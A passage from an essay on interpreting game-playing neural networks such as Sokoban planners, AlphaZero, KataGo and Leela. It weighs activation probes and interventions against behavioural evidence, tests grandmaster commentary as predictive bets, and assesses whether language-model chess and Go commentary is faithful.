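This usually leads the network to choose the shorter of two routes, because the two ends of the shorter route tend to meet first. The path channels do not represent the length of a route. An observer would still say that the network wants to finish quickly, and its training did penalize each step slightly. The case is like that of the early queen, but in a system whose workings people can trace. It also corresponds to Dennett's blurred frames, where edges appear although nothing draws them.

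Unlike Dennett, Taufeeque and colleagues had a use for the difference. They knew that the network takes whichever route connects first, so they could make it take the longer of two paths. Someone who assumed that the network wants the shortest route would expect it to take the shorter one. The two descriptions nearly always agree on ordinary levels, but the researchers knew enough about the network's internals to work out where they would give different predictions.

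It also helped with unfamiliar levels. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 grids, and on larger ones its long paths tended to fade before they were complete. The researchers got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend the paths by 1.4 and using a small probe to read off the moves.

### Whether internal evidence improves predictions

Most of these studies changed a network to see what would happen. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) asked more directly whether access to a player's internal computation helps to predict its actions. They trained several kinds of Sokoban player, then trained other networks to predict each player's next five actions on new levels. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. Some predictors received only the current state of the level and the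 player's current action, while others also received part of the player's internal computation.

One player was MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game and searches with it. Predictors given only the level were right 40 per cent of the time. When they were also given the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most, they were right 87 per cent of the time.

Activations from a network like the one that Bush and colleagues studied improved predictions only moderately. Activations from a simpler network that shows no sign of planning also helped moderately, which suggests that activations can improve a prediction just by summarising the position in a convenient form. Neither network's activations helped to predict whether the player would step on a randomly marked square within five steps. Chung and colleagues suggest that the marked square had no effect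 on the reward, so the networks may have ignored it. The predictions might have been better if the researchers had known which channels hold the plan, but the study came before that discovery.

Internal evidence is therefore useful, because it can help an observer choose which positions to test. There are far too many to try them all, but an observer who knows that the Sokoban network takes the first route to connect can tell which levels are worth trying. Those who think behaviour is enough are often right that whatever matters inside a network will eventually show up in its moves. Researchers found KataGo's trouble with looped groups by playing against it, without using probes. An observer who can run a copy of a network also doesn't need its activations to predict its next move.

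### What is left of the dispute

A follower of Dennett could accept all this and say that it belongs to the design stance, and for much of it that is right. Anyone who predicts that long paths will fade on large grids, or that a chess network's last layers will suppress a sacrifice, is reasoning about what the parts do without ascribing beliefs to the network.

The experiments with two routes are different because predicting their results requires the intentional stance. Bush and colleagues marked certain squares "never", and the network avoided them, took the long route and still solved the level. To predict this, an observer has to combine the altered plan with the goal of solving the level and ask what it would now be reasonable to do. The evidence about the plan comes from activations instead of earlier moves, but the prediction is still intentional because that depends on how the observer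 reasons from the evidence, not on its source.

This suggests treating the activations as more data in which to look for patterns. Dennett's criterion then applies to records of computation as well as records of moves. Suppose that a Sokoban player has four possible actions at each step, so that there are 1,024 possible sequences of five actions and listing one takes 10 bits. If a predictor gets all five actions right 40 per cent of the time and its errors carry no information, the simple code used earlier for chess moves needs about 7.0 bits to record the sequence. At 87 per cent it needs about 1.9. Describing MuZero's searches and actions together can therefore save about 5 bits per sequence when storing both. A description such as "It plans to push this box to the right and then go round the wall" captures a pattern found in both the searches and the actions.

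More data also means more chances to find patterns that are not there, so controls are essential. Millhouse's question of how short a program could carry out the interpretation is a good test of a probe. The Sokoban probes had only 160 weights each and read the plan for any square of any level, so the probes can hardly have contained the plans themselves. If a huge probe found king safety in a network with random parameters, the probe would be computing king safety itself.

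This account of internal evidence fits the results best. It explains why looking inside a network sometimes helps a great deal, as with MuZero, and sometimes hardly at all. It also explains why the evidence from the Hex probes could be weaker than the evidence from play. Neither activations nor play automatically takes priority as evidence, and an ascription of belief is better supported when it compresses both kinds of data.

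Fodor's demand was stronger, and the path channels come close to meeting it. Each number can be read as a particular movement from a particular square, and changing it changes what the network does. However, the channels look more like arrows on a map than the inner sentences Fodor had in mind, and they are closer to intentions than to beliefs. Leela's look-ahead meets the demand less closely, and the evidence that AlphaZero represents king safety is so far only correlational.

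The preference for short routes fails Fodor's test. Nothing in the path channels represents length, but "it prefers short routes" predicts the network's behaviour on nearly every level. If a matching structure were necessary, that statement would have to be false, like the programmer's remark about the queen. It seems better to say that the statement is true of the network's behaviour within limits set by the mechanism. This is close to Dennett's view, except that he was too ready to assume a predictor can ignore the differences between mechanisms.

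Only internal evidence can distinguish a lookup table from a system that works out the same moves. The interventions can show that a given network works out its moves, though probing can't settle whether Block was right that the difference matters. In the puzzles it solves, Leela's network chooses its first move partly by using representations of the moves that will follow, which a table of stored answers would not need.

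For KataGo and its group, the corresponding experiment would start with a probe that predicts from the activations whether a group will survive, and with controls to show that the network, rather than the probe, computes this. The researcher would then change those activations so that the probe classifies a living group as dead, and attack the group. If the activations encode the belief, KataGo should stop answering the attack but still play sensibly on the rest of the board. The researcher would have to repeat the test with search switched on, since search might find within a few hundred playouts that the group can live.

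## Judging expert commentary on engine play

Commentators constantly say that an engine wants activity for its pieces or does not fear for its king. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler said that AlphaZero's pieces "swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power" (Google DeepMind, 2018). The Week in Chess' *Game Changer (AlphaZero)* quotes him as saying that it "plays like a human on fire". Experts understand the moves better than most observers, but they can also find a reason for almost any good move, so their skill does not guarantee that we learn anything about the engine from the reasons they give.

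Some ascriptions are safe because they only report the engine's numbers. In *Game Changer*, Sadler and Regan (2019) followed AlphaZero's search in one position from a game against Stockfish. They wrote that AlphaZero thought it had a 3.5 per cent chance of choosing a queen move, meaning its policy gave the move a probability of 0.035. Training adjusts the policy to match the search's choices, so the ascription can be tested. In searches as long as those in training, moves with a policy probability of 3.5 per cent should receive about 3.5 per cent of the playouts.

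In the same position, the policy gave the highest probability, 29.8 per cent, to a bishop move, and 10.2 per cent to a pawn advance. After a search of only 64 positions, the bishop move had an expected score of 60 per cent and the pawn advance 87 per cent. With these numbers, a commentator could fairly say that AlphaZero's first instinct was the bishop move and that it soon came to think more highly of the pawn advance, but most commentary isn't based on such numbers.

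### Restating a remark as a bet

An observer can judge a remark by restating it as a prediction about something the commentator has not seen, such as later moves or the program's value estimates in new positions. For example, "It wants activity" could become the prediction that, when a separate engine rates two moves equally, AlphaZero will choose the one that gives its pieces more squares to move to. The observer then checks the prediction on games that the commentator did not base the remark on.

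An expert's remark also has to predict better than a plainer statement about the position, such as "this is the best move" or "any strong engine would play this". If the plainer statement predicts just as well, the remark may be true, but it adds nothing about this engine.

Sadler and Regan observe that AlphaZero often advances its rook's pawn, the pawn nearest the edge, until it stands close to the enemy king. Suppose an observer collects 200 new positions in which this advance is possible and reasonable. Stockfish makes the advance in 20 per cent of them, and the observer bets that AlphaZero will do so in 30 per cent. If AlphaZero advances the pawn 60 times, the bet saves

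$$60\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.2}+140\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.8}\approx 8.1\text{ bits}$$

compared with assuming that AlphaZero plays like Stockfish. That is odds of about 280 to 1 in favour of the remark. If AlphaZero advances the pawn only 40 times, the bet loses 7.4 bits. These figures are invented, but anyone with enough of an engine's games could do the calculation.

### Kramnik on king safety

One of Vladimir Kramnik's remarks about AlphaZero passes this test fairly well. McGrath and colleagues had versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training play each other, and gave Kramnik a random sample of 100 games from each pairing. He wrote his assessment before seeing their other results. He thought the version after 16,000 training steps had only a crude grasp of what the pieces are worth, while the version after 32,000 steps had a solid one. He thought the main difference between the versions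 at 32,000 and 64,000 steps was their understanding of king safety in unbalanced positions. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own.

Read as a prediction about the value estimate, the expert's comment implies that king safety should begin to count later in training than material. McGrath and colleagues found this order in their regression on AlphaZero's value estimates. Saying only that later versions are stronger would predict who wins, but not this order. However, threats and mobility began to count at about the same time as king safety, so the regression does not show that king safety was the main difference between versions.

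The regression also counts against "it does not fear for its king", if that means king safety makes no difference to AlphaZero's evaluation. Keene (2019), in *Game changer*, a review of Sadler and Regan's book, reports the opposite conclusion, that AlphaZero attacks "while keeping its own king safe". Both remarks could be right if AlphaZero values king safety but gives it up for activity more readily than human players do. Testing that would require positions where king safety and activity conflict.

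Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero acquired tactical skill, the calculation of short forcing lines, before positional skill. To test this, he chose ten tactical openings and ten quiet ones, and the researchers had an earlier and a later version of AlphaZero play 1,000 games from each set. The table shows how many Elo points stronger the later version was.

| Versions compared | Tactical openings | Quiet openings |
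|---|---|---|
| 64,000 steps against 32,000 | 365 | 343 |
| 128,000 steps against 64,000 | 152 | 123 |

If tactical skill came first, the later version's extra lead in tactical openings should shrink as training goes on. Instead it grew from 22 points to 29, and the 22-point difference is small enough to be chance. A simpler explanation is that quiet openings lead to more draws, which narrow the gap between any two players. McGrath and colleagues call the result circumstantial evidence, which may overstate its strength.

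### A pawn given up for "dynamic plusses"

In another game from *Game Changer*, AlphaZero had a pawn far advanced on Stockfish's side of the board. Sadler regarded this pawn as one of AlphaZero's strongest assets. From his experience of its play, he expected it to exchange a bishop for a knight. Instead, AlphaZero let the knight capture the pawn while it advanced its pawns on the other side of the board. The book explains that AlphaZero was trading the pawn "for a series of other dynamic plusses".

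As a prediction, the remark means that AlphaZero will give up a pawn when it gets enough in return, which is true of every strong engine. We can't use it to predict which pawns AlphaZero will give up, or for what. We would expect exactly the same moves if we were told "the sacrifice is sound", so the remark only redescribes the move AlphaZero played.

Sadler and Regan also make more specific, testable comments on this game. When AlphaZero exchanged rooks on move 51, they called it typical of AlphaZero to exchange its opponent's active pieces and leave the passive ones, and they pointed to another example on move 57. An observer could test this by predicting that, among equally good exchanges, AlphaZero will choose the one that removes the more mobile enemy piece. The observer would have to define mobility beforehand and check whether Stockfish makes the same choices. Move 57 cannot serve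 as the test because Sadler and Regan already knew how the game went.

The world champion Magnus Carlsen made a forecast of this kind after reading the book. *Book review Game Changer my book of the year* quotes his comments on a drawn game against Teimour Radjabov. He thought AlphaZero would have pushed one pawn two squares towards the enemy king and then slowly brought up two more. The reviewer took this partly as a joke, but Carlsen named particular moves in a position that was not in the book. Someone could give the position to Leela Chess Zero, though its choice would be only indirect evidence about AlphaZero.

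### Hindsight and striking games

Commentary usually goes wrong because the commentator already knows what happened. The most famous example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone from the side facing the centre. Players knew the technique, but this stone was further from the edge than usual.

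According to *What was so great about move 37*, the professional Michael Redmond, commentating live, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it because he assumed someone had entered the wrong point. Other commentators said they did not understand the move or that it was known to be bad. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, first found it odd and then beautiful. An AlphaGo researcher interviewed after the match in the University of Toronto's *Behind scenes Google DeepMind challenge match AlphaGo versus Lee Se-dol* cited Redmond as saying that the move could revolutionize the understanding of Go.

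Some commentators may have changed their minds by studying the position, but they also knew that AlphaGo had won. If it had lost, many would probably have kept their first opinion. Commentary can be worded so that it can't be wrong. For example, Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) says that a move in the fifth game, which AlphaGo also won, looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective.

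Later analysis by KataGo supports the favourable view of move 37. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played one exchange of moves first and then the same shoulder hit. This is good evidence that the move was strong, but it does not explain why AlphaGo chose it. KataGo also learned from self-play, so the two engines might share some misjudgements.

Google Arts & Culture presents the claim that no experienced human would ever have played the move. This is a claim about human players, and KataGo's human-imitation network could roughly estimate how likely they would be to play it. The researcher in the Toronto interview made a similar claim about Lee's winning move in the fourth game, saying that it surprised AlphaGo, which "thought it had a one-in-ten-thousand chance" of occurring. The number is a probability that AlphaGo assigned to the move.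 If "surprised" also means that AlphaGo had misjudged the position, one would have to check whether its value estimate fell after the move.

The choice of games causes a different problem. Sadler and Regan could choose from more than 2,000 unpublished AlphaZero games, according to The Week in Chess, and they arranged their examples by theme. Suppose that AlphaZero advanced its rook's pawn far up the board in 300 of 2,000 games, or 15 per cent. If they picked the 20 most brilliant attacks and 15 of them included this advance, readers would see it in 75 per cent of the selected games. Readers might think the advance is a habit of AlphaZero's when it is mainly a feature of brilliant attacks, whoever plays them. Kramnik's assessment is more reliable on both counts, because he worked from random samples and wrote before he knew the other results.

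### Go terms in comments on human games

Researchers have also looked inside networks for the vocabulary that commentators use. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected 9,524 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where players submitted their own games for stronger players to review. The reviewers wrote 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. The researchers ran the positions through two networks, one that had learned to imitate human moves and played at a good amateur level, and ELF OpenGo, which had learned from self-play.

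They trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a particular word. They tried the 30 most common Go terms and, as a control, 60 other words. They scored each probe by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random position whose comment contains the word than to a random position whose comment does not:

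$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{with}})>s(x_{\text{without}})\big)$$

Here $s$ is the probe's score for a position. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For "pincer", a way of attacking a stone near a corner, the AUC was 0.91 in both networks. For "atari", a threat to capture on the next move, it was 0.69 in the imitation network and 0.73 in ELF OpenGo. Across Go terms, it averaged about 0.68 and 0.70 respectively, so the probes ranked about seven in ten pairs correctly.

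The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from a random one. But some of this success may not reflect any grasp of the terms. A probe could do well on "fuseki", the opening, by detecting how few stones are on the board. The control word "opponents" had AUCs of 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms. The comments are also noisy, since reviewers often leave obvious things unmentioned. When the researchers used simple rules to detect patterns such as walls and eyes directly on the board, the average AUC rose to 0.96 and 0.98.

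The reviewers were commenting on human games, so neither network had chosen the moves. The results therefore connect the networks' activations with human vocabulary, but they cannot confirm a remark about why an engine played a move. The scores for individual words were also almost the same in the two networks, with a correlation of 0.97, although one imitated amateurs and the other was far stronger. This suggests that the scores depend mostly on the positions and on reviewers' habits. To test a remark such as "ELF OpenGo wants to cut these groups apart", researchers would need to use ELF OpenGo's own games and change the activations that the probe takes as input.

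### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Human vocabulary may have no word for some of what an engine does. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, which later appeared in the journal *PNAS*, tried to find such concepts in AlphaZero and teach them to people. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. In each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected as clearly worse. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that separates the two:

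$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t\le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations $t$ steps into the chosen and rejected lines. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$ makes the concept depend on few activations, just as the penalty does in McGrath and colleagues' probes. The inequality is reversed for concepts that describe something AlphaZero avoids.

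Most of the directions were useless for teaching. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because activations from AlphaZero's games did not reconstruct them better than activations from human games did.

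Four leading grandmasters took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper reports the scores without the players' names. The puzzle counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages and totals.

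| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, an increase this large would happen by chance only a few times in a hundred. But the researchers acknowledge that difficulty varied, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. Such a group might also have improved, just by getting used to the kinds of moves AlphaZero plays. The researchers did run this comparison with the student network, which improved much less when it trained on random positions.

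In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked a knight with its bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated the bishop to another square. The grandmaster had moved the bishop to that square directly. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the detour "clever", because the pawn that had moved became a target. This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards. On a different concept, playing for space when behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

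The grandmasters called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural", but one described a quiet defensive move as "within [the] human perspective". Another criticised AlphaZero for forcing an immediate draw when other moves would have given its opponent chances to go wrong, saying that "An engine doesn't understand the concept of practical play". This remark is useful because it can be tested. If it is right, then when several moves all lead to a draw, AlphaZero will show no preference for the ones that are hardest for a human opponent to answer. The researchers' explanation, that AlphaZero trained against itself and assumes an equally strong opponent, leads to the same prediction.

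A concept that helps a person predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions is a good candidate for a real pattern in Dennett's sense. Assuming 30 legal moves in each puzzle, going from 13 correct predictions to 24 would save about 0.8 bits per move. But that saving applies only to positions chosen to show the concepts. The grandmasters also saw examples, not the direction $v$, so they may have learned something different from what the researchers extracted.

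It is less clear that people had missed these patterns. The novelty test compared how AlphaZero's network represents two sets of games, so it did not test what grandmasters know. Schut and colleagues note that players already knew the idea of provoking a pawn with a bishop. They suggest that AlphaZero differs mainly in when it applies such ideas and how it combines them. The study is therefore better evidence that these grandmasters had overlooked uses of familiar ideas than that they lacked the ideas.

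### Commentary by language models

Language models can now write commentary on any number of games. Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) connected one to Leela Chess Zero in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*. Their system, LLAMIA, converts activations from near the end of Leela's network into 32 inputs that the language model processes alongside words. A comparison version received only text listing Leela's preferred moves, their probabilities and their values.

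On G-Eval, in which another language model grades the text, LLAMIA's commentary scored 0.75 and the text-only version's scored 0.40. On BLEU-2, which measures how many words and word pairs a comment shares with a human reference, LLAMIA's comments on single moves scored 45.8 and the text-only version's scored 33.2. Twelve chess players compared the two systems' commentary and preferred LLAMIA's in 72.2 per cent of 180 judgements. They found a larger difference in strategic insight than in factual accuracy.

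None of these evaluations measures whether the commentary is true of Leela. A human reference shows what a person would say about a move, and a player can find an explanation insightful even if it has nothing to do with the engine's choice. Training also rewarded both versions according to the evaluation scores, so they learned to write commentary that scored well. When the researchers shuffled the 32 inputs, LLAMIA's performance fell towards that of the text-only version, so it was using information from Leela. It could still have been describing Leela's reasons incorrectly.

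Other researchers check commentary against the board. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) introduces a method that splits a comment into single claims and checks the factual ones with chess software and engine analysis. The method can catch a comment that mentions a nonexistent threat, but according to the paper, computation alone cannot settle claims about plans. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) judges explanations by whether the recommended move is good, whether the supporting lines contain mistakes, and whether the text is coherent. An explanation could pass all three tests and still not give the reason the model chose the move. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions* (2026) addresses whether language models' explanations of their own choices match how they made them.

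Go has the same difficulty. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes LoGos, a language model that recommends and explains moves. Its training data include 100,000 comments from public sources and 10 million positions that KataGo had analysed. LoGos thus learned much of its vocabulary from the comments and its moves from KataGo's analysis. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a fine-tuned version and found that its use of Go terms did not reliably change when the researchers changed the relevant stones. It also recognised atari less accurately in larger groups.

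The method closest to a bet comes from *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026). One model describes a strategy in words, another player tries to follow it against several possible replies, and an engine evaluates the resulting positions. A vague description fails because the player can't tell what to do. This measures whether a description helps someone play well, but a small change would let it test whether the description is true of the engine. Readers would predict the engine's next moves, some with the commentary and others with only a list of good moves.

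The claim "this group is alive" can be checked more directly. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) uses data that pair comments from the Go Teaching Ladder with KataGo's win rates, expected lines of play and ownership predictions for about 69,000 positions. A researcher could compare a comment about a group with KataGo's ownership prediction for its points, then attack the group to see whether KataGo's moves fit that prediction. If the group forms a loop, KataGo may predict that it will survive when it is already lost. A commentator who said "this group is alive" would then be wrong, even though "KataGo believes this group is alive" would be true.
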